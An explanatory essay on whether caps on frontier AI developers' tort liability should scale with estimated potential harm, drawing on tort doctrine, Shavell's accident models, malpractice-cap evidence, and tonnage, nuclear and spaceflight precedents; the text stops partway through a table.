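# Should the limit on AI developers' liability rise with the harm their models could cause?

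## What a liability cap is and what it would mean to scale one

A liability cap is a legal limit on how much a person or company must pay for harm. For example, the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, limits what the American nuclear power industry must pay in damages if a reactor releases radiation. Victims bear any losses above the cap unless a government covers them.

Lawyers and economists debate whether a cap should apply to frontier AI developers, the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws and bills often identify these companies by the computing power they use in training, commonly more than 10^26 operations. Lawmakers could leave the companies' liability unlimited, fix a maximum in dollars, or adopt a harm-scaled cap, which is set in proportion to an advance estimate of the harm an activity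 could cause.

A harm-scaled cap is based on potential harm, which is the loss an activity could plausibly cause. This differs from the actual loss, which nobody knows until afterwards, and from the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, but a harm-scaled cap would be based on the potential harm of $10 trillion.

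### How tort law makes a company pay

Tort law lets people sue for money when someone else's conduct has injured them or damaged their property. In the United States, judges have made most of it case by case, and each state has its own version. Its broadest rule is a duty to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it.

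A business that buys access to an AI model can bargain over who pays if the model fails, and the contract may well limit the developer's share. A family that loses power because an attacker used the model against the electricity grid has no such contract, so its loss is third-party harm. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, would give developers and customers wide freedom to divide losses by contract, but would make an exception for third-party harm because the victims had no chance to negotiate.

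In most tort suits, the person suing must prove negligence, meaning the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability removes that requirement. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024) gives the examples of a company that blasts with dynamite and a neighbor who keeps a tiger. Each must pay for any resulting injuries, even after taking sensible precautions, because the law treats the activity itself as abnormally dangerous.

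Weil also shows that the negligence question tends to be narrow. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, a court might ask whether an AI developer ran the usual safety tests before releasing a model, but not whether releasing it was reasonable at all.

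The standard of liability determines whether a company pays, and a cap limits how much it pays. Lawmakers can set the two independently. The nuclear industry has strict liability with a cap, while AI developers in the United States today mostly face negligence liability without one.

Courts award two main kinds of damages. Compensatory damages cover the victim's loss, such as medical bills or a destroyed building. Punitive damages go beyond the loss to punish or deter. A cap can apply to either kind or to both, so two laws with the same dollar limit may expose a company to quite different total damages.

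A corporation's shareholders are also generally not liable for its debts, because the corporation is a separate legal person that owns its own property and owes its own debts. If an AI developer goes bankrupt, an investor who bought $1 million of its stock loses the $1 million, but the victims cannot take the investor's house. Even the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a very strict model bill that the advocacy group drafted for state legislatures, keeps this rule. It covers people who exercise day-to-day managerial authority over an AI model's development or release, but not passive investors or lenders.

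### Four limits that are easy to confuse

A legal cap on damages, like the one for nuclear power, comes from a statute or a court. Once the company has paid up to the cap, it owes the victims nothing more, even if it has plenty of money left.

A cap on regulatory fines does not limit what victims can recover, because fines normally go to the government. Governments can fine a company for breaking a rule even if nobody was hurt, and statutes often set a maximum. The Future of Life Institute bill, for example, limits civil penalties to $5 million per violation, with an exception for harm to critical infrastructure, but puts no limit on the damages that victims can claim.

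Insurers set a policy limit, which is the most they will pay under a contract. There is usually one limit for each claim and a higher one for the whole policy period. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a technology company with a per-claim limit of $5 million that suffers a data breach and then faces 50 lawsuits. Since all 50 arise from the same event, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total. If the courts awarded the customers $30 million, the company would still owe $25 million. The company must also cover any losses its policy excludes. Trout considers it "all but guaranteed" that existing policies exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and critical infrastructure failure, which are among the more obvious ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

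Some laws set a financial responsibility requirement, which makes a company hold at least a set amount of insurance or assets. This can look like a cap because it comes with a dollar figure, but it doesn't limit what the company can owe. For example, a driver who carries the legal minimum of car insurance and causes more damage than it covers still owes the difference.

Finally, a company's assets limit its liability in practice. A court can order a developer to pay $500 billion, but the victims cannot collect money the developer does not have. Such a company is judgment-proof, and its liability is, as Friedman (2025) writes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, "effectively capped" at its ability to pay. This cap changes with the company's finances, and no legislature sets it.

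### What each rule would make a developer pay

In its simplest form, a cap follows this rule:

payment = min(harm, cap)

The developer pays the harm or the cap, whichever is smaller. With no cap, the payment always equals the harm. With a fixed cap, the law sets one dollar figure for every developer it covers. A harm-scaled cap replaces that single figure with a calculation for each model:

cap = k × potential harm

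Here k is a fraction that the legislature chooses, and somebody has to estimate the potential harm before anything goes wrong.

Immunity above a threshold does not fit the formula. In its pure form, the developer pays in full for harm up to the threshold and nothing for an event that exceeds it. Under a fixed cap, the developer still pays the capped amount when the harm exceeds the cap.

The table below applies these rules to three losses. For a sense of scale, the Future of Life Institute bill classes property damage above $1 billion as catastrophic. Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. The fixed cap of $200 billion is an example from *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024). The remaining numbers are illustrative.

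| Rule | Loss of $1 billion | Loss of $100 billion | Loss of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $1 billion | $100 billion | $10 trillion |
| Fixed cap of $200 billion | $1 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| Harm-scaled cap, k = 10%, potential harm estimated at $20 billion (cap: $2 billion) | $1 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Harm-scaled cap, k = 10%, potential harm estimated at $10 trillion (cap: $1 trillion) | $1 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
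| Immunity above $10 billion | $1 billion | $0 | $0 |

All the rules give the same answer for the smallest loss, so the disagreement is about rare and very large events. The two harm-scaled rows also show how much liability depends on the advance estimate of harm. If two developers' models each caused $100 billion of damage, one developer would owe $2 billion and the other $100 billion, only because someone had earlier judged the first model to be less dangerous. If that judgment was wrong, the victims would bear the losses above the lower cap.

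If the cap is set at 100% of the estimated harm (k = 100%) and the estimate captures the worst harm the model could cause, then no loss can exceed the cap, and the rule is identical to unlimited liability. A harm-scaled cap therefore limits liability only if the legislature sets k below 100%, or if the estimate leaves out the worst outcomes, by mistake or on purpose.

Unlimited liability is also, in a sense, already proportional to harm. Weil and Arnold say one advantage of liability is that it "scales automatically with the risk." A developer that does ten times the damage owes ten times as much, and nobody has to forecast the damage first. A harm-scaled cap gives up part of that proportionality, presumably so that a company or its insurer can plan around a known maximum.

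These are amounts that a developer would owe. What the victims could collect depends on the company's resources as well:

amount collected = min(harm, cap, assets + insurance)

A developer with $50 billion in combined assets and insurance would pay $50 billion after a $10 trillion disaster, whether its liability was unlimited, capped at $1 trillion or capped at $200 billion. The choice between the three would make no difference to its victims unless the law also required more insurance or brought in money from another source.

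### Who favors what

Few authors have proposed a strictly proportional cap for AI, and most of the debate is between unlimited liability and a fixed cap. The Future of Life Institute wants strict liability for catastrophic harm with no limit on damages. Weil also rejects a nuclear-style cap, but would have regulators set insurance requirements by the maximum harm a system would likely cause, so required coverage would rise with the danger while liability stayed unlimited. In a 2024 paper, Trout argues for strict liability that falls on the developer alone, with compulsory insurance and a fixed cap well above what developers could pay from their own funds. Friedman would make AI companies cover damages that a rival cannot pay, each in proportion to its own risk.

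On the other side, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes shielding developers from tort suits over customers' misuse of their models if the developers opt in to certification by private bodies that the government oversees. This shield depends on certification and the type of claim, so it is not a cap under the formula above. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defends ordinary negligence as the main basis of liability, but considers liability after harm occurs inadequate by itself and calls for regulation beforehand.

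### How far US tort law already reaches

No general cap protects AI developers in the United States today. Tort liability applies by default, as Ball points out in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, and no law exempts software. Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability, covers only content from third parties, such as the sites' users. Many states do cap punitive damages, or damages for pain and suffering in certain kinds of suit, and the caps that are general would also apply to AI cases.

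Recent legislation has not changed this picture much. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In Congress, a House draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026), and a Senate draft would create a duty of care and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

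Even without a cap, a developer would not necessarily have to pay for every large harm. The standard introduction to the subject is *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer for the research organization RAND by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024). It finds that developers face considerable exposure under existing law, particularly if they skip safety practices common in the industry, because courts treat industry custom as strong evidence of what reasonable care requires. In an example from Van der Merwe and colleagues, researchers test a model's abilities by prompting it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines around the world. The developer could plausibly be liable for careless containment.

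Two years later, the legal basis for liability is much the same. Ramakrishnan writes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that "clearly applies" to AI developers. Products liability, a set of partly strict rules for defective goods, might also apply, but no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities is less likely to apply. Weil argues that courts should extend it to frontier AI, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges are hesitant to add to the list of such activities and typically decline to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects they have already sold.

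Court cases have so far resolved little about AI developers' liability. Courts have begun to hear a first large batch of suits about chatbots, including claims over suicides. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle one of the best known, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, along with four related cases. Settlements compensate families but give later courts no final ruling to follow, and even a ruling on one person's death would leave much of the law on mass disasters untested.

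It is especially unclear whether developers would be liable when third parties misuse their models. According to the RAND primer, most American courts will hold a defendant liable for negligently enabling someone else to do harm if that harm was reasonably foreseeable. Developers have publicly discussed misuse of their models, which helps a plaintiff show that they foresaw it. But some courts interpret foreseeability narrowly, and states could disagree about AI as they have about the liability of gun manufacturers.

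Other gaps depend on the type of loss. Negligence law mainly covers physical injury and property damage, and imposes a duty to prevent purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer's negligence causes an AI sales agent to malfunction and defraud a consumer, and under current doctrine neither the developer nor anyone else would be liable. Much of the damage from a large financial disruption could go uncompensated for the same reason. Victims abroad face a further obstacle because countries have different compensation standards and it may be unclear whose courts and law apply (Tran 2026, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*).

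The size of a disaster can make it harder for victims to recover damages. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that judges sometimes find ways to restrict a company's liability for large-scale harm on the ground that "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability would be unfair or bad for society. This is a limit of sorts, but nobody can know its amount in advance. If judges impose full liability, the RAND authors warn, the damages could bankrupt a developer, which would then pay no more for any further harm.

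## How a cap changes the precautions a developer takes

Damages compensate victims after an accident, but the prospect of paying them can also lead a company to take precautions, which economists call "care". For an AI developer, care includes testing a model for dangerous abilities, protecting it from theft and monitoring how customers use it. A cap can weaken the incentive to take care because it limits how much the developer saves by avoiding a disaster.

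### How liability leads a company to take care

The standard model comes largely from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives the example of an activity that may cause an accident with a loss of 100. The injurer, meaning the person or company that might cause the accident, chooses among three levels of care:

| Level of care | None | Moderate | High |
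|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Chance of accident | 15% | 10% | 8% |
| Expected harm | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Total cost to society | 15 | 13 | 14 |

Moderate care is best for society because it costs 3 and prevents 5 in expected harm, while high care would cost another 3 and prevent only another 2. Even a perfect liability rule would therefore not minimize the number of accidents.

Without liability, the injurer takes no care, because it would pay for the care while other people got the benefit. Strict liability makes the injurer pay for all the harm, so its costs match the bottom row of the table and it chooses moderate care. Negligence can lead to the same choice. If courts require moderate care, an injurer that takes it spends 3 and owes nothing after an accident, while an injurer that takes none can expect to pay 15.

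In symbols, an injurer that spends x on care has a probability p(x) of causing harm h. Under strict liability it minimizes x + p(x)h, which is also the cost to society. A cap changes the injurer's side of the calculation:

injurer's cost = x + p(x) × min(h, cap)

Society still bears the full h, so the level of care that is cheapest for the injurer may no longer be the best one.

In Shavell's example, moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance of an accident by five percentage points. Under strict liability with a cap, it lowers the injurer's expected liability by 5% of the cap, so it is worth taking only if the cap is at least 60. The injurer would still take moderate care under a cap of 80 but would take no care under a cap of 50.

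Under negligence, the injurer would still take care at a lower cap. Moderate care would free the injurer from all damages instead of reducing them by a third, so it would save 15% of the cap and be worthwhile at any cap above 20. This matters for AI because American developers mostly face negligence liability today.

However, negligence only encourages the precautions that courts think to consider. Shavell points out that courts tend to overlook behavior they cannot easily observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. Safety research is particularly hard to assess, because a court would have to judge whether an investigation looked worthwhile years earlier. A company may even avoid investigating a possible safety improvement, since its own records could later prove that the opportunity existed. Safe harbor laws, which protect companies from suits if they follow certain rules, raise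 a related concern. Weil and Arnold expect such laws to greatly reduce developers' incentives to take any precaution the rules do not expressly require.

### What a $20 billion cap does to a $50 million precaution

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer is about to release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. It could first spend $50 million on security and testing, which would halve that chance and cut society's expected loss from $1 billion to $500 million.

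Now suppose the developer is strictly liable up to a cap of $20 billion and could pay that amount. Its expected payment is $20 million without the precaution and $10 million with it. The precaution costs $50 million and would reduce the expected payment by only $10 million, so the developer doesn't take it.

The precaution pays for itself only above a certain cap:

break-even cap = cost of precaution ÷ reduction in probability = $50 million ÷ 0.0005 = $100 billion

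| Liability limit | Expected payment without precaution | Expected payment with precaution | Developer's saving | Worth $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | No |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | Break-even |
| $200 billion | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million | Yes |
| No cap | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million | Yes |

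Since $20 billion is 2% of the $1 trillion loss, the developer receives 2% of the benefit of making the disaster less likely, so it will take only precautions whose benefits are at least 50 times their cost. The developer's share shrinks as the possible loss grows, and would be 0.2% for a $10 trillion loss.

A harm-scaled cap would keep the developer's share of a precaution's benefit constant, as long as the estimate of potential harm was accurate. If the legislature set the cap at 10% of potential harm, the developer would receive 10% of the benefit whether the disaster would cost $1 trillion or $10 trillion. In the example, the cap would be $100 billion and the developer would just break even on the precaution. At 20%, the developer would have a clear reason to take it.

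Negligence liability would lower the break-even cap here too. If courts considered the precaution part of reasonable care, a developer that took it would owe nothing after a disaster. The break-even cap would then be $50 billion, so a $20 billion cap would still be too low for the precaution to pay for itself.

A cap matters less for the many precautions that also prevent smaller accidents. Suppose the same $50 million precaution would also reduce the chance of a separate $1 billion accident from 10% to 5%. That would save the developer another $50 million in expected liability, so the developer would take the precaution even under the $20 billion cap. A low cap therefore mainly discourages precautions that protect only against catastrophes.

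The developer also acts on the risk it perceives, which may differ from the true risk. If it believed the chance of disaster was 1 in 10,000, the precaution would appear to save it only $50 million even with unlimited liability, and the break-even cap would rise to $1 trillion. Trout expects developers to underestimate the risks, because those that underestimate them most are likely to be the most successful. But Shavell notes that people who dislike risk respond more strongly to a small chance of a large payment than to its average cost. Managers who fear bankruptcy might therefore take more care than the table indicates.

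### Precautions that make a disaster smaller

Some precautions limit the damage after something goes wrong. A developer could release a model to a few customers first, or build a system for quickly shutting down every copy it runs. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, notes that the results of the basic liability model also hold when care affects the size of the harm. An injurer that pays for all the harm has as much reason to reduce the size of accidents as their likelihood.

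A fixed cap can remove a developer's financial incentive to make a disaster less harmful. Suppose a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would cause a $1 trillion loss. A shutdown system that reduced the loss to $300 billion, without changing the chance, would lower society's expected loss by $700 million. But with a $20 billion cap, the developer would pay $20 billion after either disaster, so it would gain nothing from the system. It would benefit only if the system brought the loss below the cap. Reducing the loss to $5 billion, for instance, would lower the developer's expected payment by $15 million.

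Immunity above a threshold can penalize precautions that make a disaster smaller. If a developer owed nothing for disasters causing more than $10 billion in harm, reducing the harm from $100 billion to $9 billion would increase what the developer owed from zero to $9 billion.

A harm-scaled cap can reward a developer for buying the shutdown system. Assume again that the cap is 10% of potential harm. If the estimators take the system into account, they will lower their estimate of potential harm from $1 trillion to $300 billion, and the cap will fall from $100 billion to $30 billion. The developer's expected payment then drops by $70 million, from $100 million to $30 million, so it would buy a system that cost $50 million.

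This works only if the estimate depends on the developer's precautions. If a law based the estimate entirely on the computing power used in training, the cap would stay at $100 billion. A $300 billion disaster would still exceed it, and the developer would again save nothing.

Under a cap that rises with estimated harm, a developer saves money when the estimate falls, whether or not the danger has fallen too. A developer that persuaded the assessors to credit a useless shutdown system would get the same lower cap as one whose system worked. Weil and Arnold consider a tax on AI risk impractical because nobody can feasibly measure the risk in advance, and a harm-scaled cap faces much the same difficulty. Unlimited liability avoids this problem because a developer saves money by reducing the actual harm, at least up to the amount it could pay.

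### Taking more care and doing less

A company can reduce risk by being more careful or by doing less of the risky activity. In Trout's example of driving, care is how cautiously someone drives each mile, and activity is the number of miles. An AI developer takes more care when it tests a model more thoroughly, and reduces its activity when it trains fewer models or decides not to release one. Some decisions involve both, such as delaying a release by three months to run more tests.

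Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared how the two liability rules affect incentives to reduce accident losses. In the 2005 version of the model, an injurer engages in an activity z times and gets a benefit b(z). The best outcome for society maximizes:

b(z) − z(x + p(x)h)

Under strict liability, the injurer bears every cost in this expression, so it chooses the right amount of activity as well as the right level of care. Under negligence, a careful injurer pays for its care, x, but not for the expected harm, p(x)h, so it engages in too much of the activity.

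In the first table, each round of the activity with moderate care costs society 13, with 3 for care and 10 in expected harm. Under strict liability, an injurer will go ahead only if the activity is worth more than 13 to it. Under negligence, it will go ahead if the activity is worth more than 3 to it, even though the expected harm is still 10.

Adding a cap of 80 to strict liability leaves care at the moderate level but lowers the injurer's cost per round from 13 to 11. The injurer will then go ahead with a round worth 12 to it, even though that round costs society 13. A cap can therefore increase activity without affecting care.

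Under a negligence rule, a cap would have less influence on how many models a developer releases. If a developer is confident that courts will find it was careful, it expects to owe nothing after a disaster, with or without a cap.

### Would a cap above $200 billion produce more care?

Trout (2024) argues that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would probably lead developers to reduce their activity without taking more care. Trout reasons that safety spending on rare, extreme risks is "likely inelastic," meaning it responds little to stronger incentives. The paper gives no model or data to support the $200 billion figure.

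Raising a cap may not change the precautions a developer takes. In Shavell's example, raising the cap from 60 to 100 reduces activity but does not increase care, because the only remaining precaution costs more than it is worth. In the AI example, the $50 million precaution is already worth its cost to the developer at a cap of $100 billion, so raising the cap from $200 billion to $1 trillion would not change the developer's decision.

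Suppose another precaution would also reduce the chance of the $1 trillion disaster by 1 in 2,000, but would cost $150 million. It would still reduce expected harm by $500 million. With a $200 billion cap, though, the developer would save only $100 million in expected liability, so it would decline. It would take the precaution only if the cap were above $300 billion.

Trout's claim therefore depends on whether developers have worthwhile precautions that are too expensive to pay off when liability is capped at $200 billion. For a precaution that reduces the chance of a $1 trillion loss by 1 in 2,000, this means one costing between $100 million and $500 million. For a $10 trillion loss, the range is $100 million to $5 billion. Developers could probably find something useful to buy in such a wide range, although nobody seems to have measured this.

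Trout's 2025 paper gives some reason to think that useful safety research remains to be done. It finds that the industry underinvests in this research, partly because much of the cost is upfront and partly because the benefits spill over to others. Large upfront costs could make safety spending rise in jumps. A developer might ignore several moderate increases in its liability, then fund a research program once the expected saving exceeded the cost. A higher cap would do less about spillovers, since a developer would still have little reason to pay for research that makes its competitors' models safer.

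The effect of a cap also depends on the developer's assets. If a developer and its insurers could pay no more than $200 billion, raising the cap above that amount would have little effect on the developer's care or its level of activity.

Even if Trout is right about care, less activity is not necessarily bad. Suppose the developer in the example has taken the $50 million precaution, and releasing the model would earn it $300 million before that cost. The remaining expected harm is $500 million, but with a $200 billion cap the developer expects to pay only $100 million. It releases the model, and society loses unless other people benefit by more than $250 million. Trout defends the cap partly by arguing that AI may bring large benefits to people other than its developers. The case for capping liability at $200 billion therefore depends on those benefits as well as on the claim about care.

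### Evidence from caps on malpractice damages

No country has tried different liability caps on AI developers and compared the results. The closest evidence comes mainly from medicine, because many American states have capped what patients can recover for malpractice. These laws usually limit noneconomic damages, such as compensation for pain and suffering, but not payments for medical bills and lost wages. If liability makes doctors and hospitals more careful, injuries to patients should increase after a state adopts a cap.

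Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found such an increase. They studied Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which all adopted caps between 2003 and 2005. For each state, they compared the change in hospital safety after the cap with the change over the same period in states that had not adopted one. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of permanent differences between states and of national trends that affect all states equally.

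*The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022) describes a 2020 draft of the study, which used hospital discharge records from 31 states for 1999 to 2010 to track 22 indicators of patient safety. Four of the five states that adopted caps set them at $250,000 to $500,000, and Florida's limits were higher. After the caps, preventable adverse events rose by about 16%, while malpractice payouts per physician fell by about 31%.

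In a 2015 review for the legal site Jotwell, based on an earlier draft, Nora Freeman Engstrom explains that the injuries increased gradually and deaths did not noticeably rise. She cautions that the indicators come from billing records, which miss some injuries, and that, as the authors concede, another change in health care or regulation in the five states might have caused the increase.

Most other studies have not found that caps harm patients. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes, Blumenkranz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of malpractice risk, including a draft by Zabinski and Black. Of the 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with liability risk and five found limited evidence of one. Of the 12 studies that used other measures, such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction, seven found no link and five found one in some of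 their analyses.

Courtemanche and Garuccio's *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (2026), a newer and larger review, considered more than 100 pieces of evidence and similarly concluded that caps on noneconomic damages generally did not worsen patients' outcomes. It found exceptions, including Zabinski and Black's result and a study that found an increase in deaths from medical complications. The review also covers an extreme case, in which military doctors are immune from malpractice suits by active-duty patients. Researchers found that this immunity reduced diagnostic procedures but found no evidence that it affected birth outcomes.

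Because serious medical errors are rare, a study with too few patients or states can easily find no effect when there is one. Needleman argues that much of the research has this problem, and says that in all but one of the studies of tort reform that Mello and colleagues reviewed, the estimates were consistent with lower liability leading to worse care. Courtemanche and Garuccio acknowledge the problem but still judge that the evidence favors the view that lower liability does not worsen care. Needleman was arguing for a higher cap in California, and a hospital association funded Courtemanche and Garuccio's work, so neither paper is entirely disinterested.

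Caps might also reduce precautions that were not worth taking. Doctors sometimes order unnecessary tests or procedures to protect themselves from lawsuits, which is called defensive medicine. Courtemanche and Garuccio infer that caps reduce it, since some treatments become less common while patients do no worse. In Shavell's model, companies that cannot predict what courts will require may take excessive care because they fear being found negligent by mistake. An AI developer could react the same way to a vague legal standard, but that would not help explain why it neglected a precaution worth ten times its cost.

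Evidence from other kinds of accidents is also mixed. Engstrom describes research on no-fault laws, which reduce or remove drivers' liability for crashes. Some researchers found markedly more road deaths after New Zealand and Quebec adopted such laws, while others found no effect in American states. Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, explain that less liability could even prevent accidents, because it may lower the prices of medicines and safety equipment so that people buy more of them. Van Rooij and Brownlee, in *Does Tort Deter?*, call the evidence on whether liability prevents harmful behavior inconclusive.

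A liability cap probably affects doctors' precautions less than it would affect AI developers'. Engstrom notes that only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, that most doctors have malpractice insurance, and that a doctor's premium usually doesn't depend on past claims. A careless doctor therefore rarely pays for the harm. An AI developer that caused a famous disaster would almost certainly face lawsuits, and existing insurance would cover little of the loss. If a cap leads even insured doctors to injure more patients, a developer with more of its own money at stake might respond more strongly.

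The standard of care may also affect precautions more than the size of the damages does. *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found no evidence that care got worse after states capped damages, but some evidence that it improved when the law began to hold doctors to higher clinical standards. Courts can apply well-established standards in medicine, but frontier AI has far fewer, so the negligence rule may give developers less guidance and their precautions may depend more on how much they could owe.

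The malpractice studies also concern injuries frequent enough for researchers to compare thousands of patients before and after a law changes. A $1 trillion AI disaster might happen once or never, so if a cap led developers to neglect precautions against it, researchers might see nothing unusual in accident records until the disaster occurred.

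## Laws that already tie liability limits to the size of a danger

A liability cap that rises with potential harm would be new for AI, but shipping, nuclear power and spaceflight have used similar rules for decades. Most of these rules use a proxy, an easily measured quantity that tends to rise with the danger, such as the size of a ship. Some cap what a company can owe, while others only require it to show that it can pay a certain amount.

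| Activity | What determines the amount | Who calculates it | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping, under an international treaty | Gross tonnage | Anyone, from the ship's papers | Caps liability |
| Oil tankers in the United States | Gross tonnage and type of hull | Anyone, using rates the Coast Guard updates | Caps liability, with broad exceptions |
| Mid-sized American nuclear reactors | Heat output and nearby population | The operator, subject to the regulator's approval | Sets required cover |
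| American space launches | Simulated accidents | The regulator | Sets required insurance, and also caps liability for damage to government property |

### Ships and their tonnage

A 1976 treaty sets a higher liability limit for owners of large ships than for owners of small ones. *Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims (LLMC)*, a summary by the United Nations shipping agency, the IMO, lists separate limits for property damage and for deaths and injuries. Both rise with gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume.

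The treaty states its limits in Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), a unit that the International Monetary Fund bases on several major currencies. One SDR is worth somewhat more than a US dollar. Since June 2015, the limit for property damage has risen in steps, much like income tax:

- 1.51 million SDR for a ship of up to 2,000 tons
- 604 SDR more for each ton from 2,001 to 30,000
- 453 SDR more for each ton from 30,001 to 70,000
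- 302 SDR more for each ton above 70,000

For a 50,000-ton ship, the calculation is:

1.51 million + (28,000 × 604) + (20,000 × 453) = 27.5 million SDR

The limit for deaths and injuries is twice as high at every size.

| Gross tonnage | Property limit (SDR) | Property limit per ton (SDR) | Death and injury limit (SDR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.5 million | 755 | 3.0 million |
| 50,000 | 27.5 million | 550 | 55.0 million |
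| 100,000 | 45.6 million | 456 | 91.2 million |

If the 50,000-ton ship destroyed a pier worth 500 million SDR, its owner would owe 27.5 million, or 5.5% of the loss. The limit also rises more slowly than the ship's size, so a 100,000-ton ship has a limit only about two-thirds higher.

The cap is very hard to break. To recover more than the cap, a victim must prove that the owner intended the loss, or acted recklessly while knowing that the loss would probably result. Ordinary carelessness isn't enough, so an insurer can be fairly confident about the most it will have to pay.

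Inflation has been more of a problem. Seventeen years after countries adopted the treaty, its limits had become too low to cover possible claims, as Martínez Gutiérrez explains in *1996 Protocol*. In 1996, countries agreed on higher limits and a faster procedure for updating them, which they used in 2015 to raise the limits by another 51%.

American law also uses tonnage to limit liability for oil spills, but takes the design of the ship into account. Under the U.S. Code's *Limits on liability*, the owner of a large tanker with a double hull owes at most $1,900 per gross ton or $16 million, whichever is greater. For a tanker with a single hull, which is more likely to leak if something pierces it, the figures are $3,000 per ton or $22 million. At these rates, the owner of a 50,000-ton tanker could owe up to $95 million if it has a double hull and $150 million if it has a single one. The limits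 now in force are higher because the Coast Guard adjusts them for inflation, as it did in its *Consumer Price Index Adjustments of Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Limits* (2022).

The hull rule resembles the harm-scaled cap that falls when an AI developer buys a shutdown system. A shipowner who chooses the safer double-hull design gets a lower liability cap, and an inspector can easily confirm that the second hull exists.

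### Nuclear reactors and their neighbors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the operators of American reactors to show that they could pay a certain amount after an accident. For mid-sized reactors, the amount comes from a formula in the eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations:

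required cover = $185 × thermal power in kilowatts × population factor

Thermal power is the heat a reactor produces, and the reactor's license states the maximum. To find the population factor, the operator draws a circle around the reactor with a radius in miles equal to the square root of the thermal power in megawatts. For each community at least partly inside the circle, the operator divides the population by the square of its distance from the reactor in miles, then adds up the results. A total of 1,000 or less gives a factor of 1, and the factor rises in five steps of 0.2 to reach 2 for totals above 9,000.

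Consider a reactor with a thermal power of 100 megawatts. Its circle has a radius of 10 miles, and the base amount is $185 × 100,000, or $18.5 million. Suppose three towns lie inside the circle:

| Town | Population | Distance | Population ÷ distance² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 4 miles | 2,500 |
| B | 18,000 | 3 miles | 2,000 |
| C | 81,000 | 9 miles | 1,000 |

The total is 5,500, which gives a factor of 1.6 and required cover of $29.6 million. Town C has the most people but adds the least to the total because it is farthest away. The same reactor in an empty desert would need only $18.5 million in cover.

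The operator can meet the requirement with insurance, its own funds or both. The formula doesn't cap what the operator owes, and other parts of nuclear law determine who pays for losses above the required cover.

The formula sets the required cover between $4.5 million and $74 million. A reactor with 400 megawatts of thermal power needs the maximum wherever it is, and one with 200 megawatts needs it in a crowded area. Reactors that can generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity fall under a different rule, which requires $500 million in cover plus a share in an industry-wide insurance plan. A company can therefore avoid most of the requirement by designing a reactor to generate 99 megawatts of electricity instead of 100, which hardly reduces the danger.

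The formula also doesn't add up the cover for reactors that share a site. The operator needs only the highest amount that any one of them would require, so ten identical reactors need no more cover than one. That would be reasonable if reactors always failed separately, but several failed together at Fukushima in Japan in 2011.

Regulators have amended this rule only four times since 1960. It still refers to the 1950 census, although it allows operators to use later data.

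### Rockets and the maximum probable loss

Before a company launches a rocket under an American license, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates how much damage the launch could do. The eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* calls this estimate the maximum probable loss and defines it as the greatest loss "reasonably expected" from the launch. The FAA counts even very unlikely losses, down to a probability of 1 in 10 million for harm to the public and 1 in 100,000 for harm to government property and personnel.

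The company submits technical information, and the FAA has 90 days to answer. According to a report by the FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024), a group of industry representatives that advised the agency, the FAA simulates a very large number of possible accidents to find the probability of different losses. It counts each casualty as a loss of $3 million.

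The following numbers are invented, but they show how the cut-off works:

| Probability of at least this many casualties | Casualties | Loss at $3 million each |
|---|---|---|
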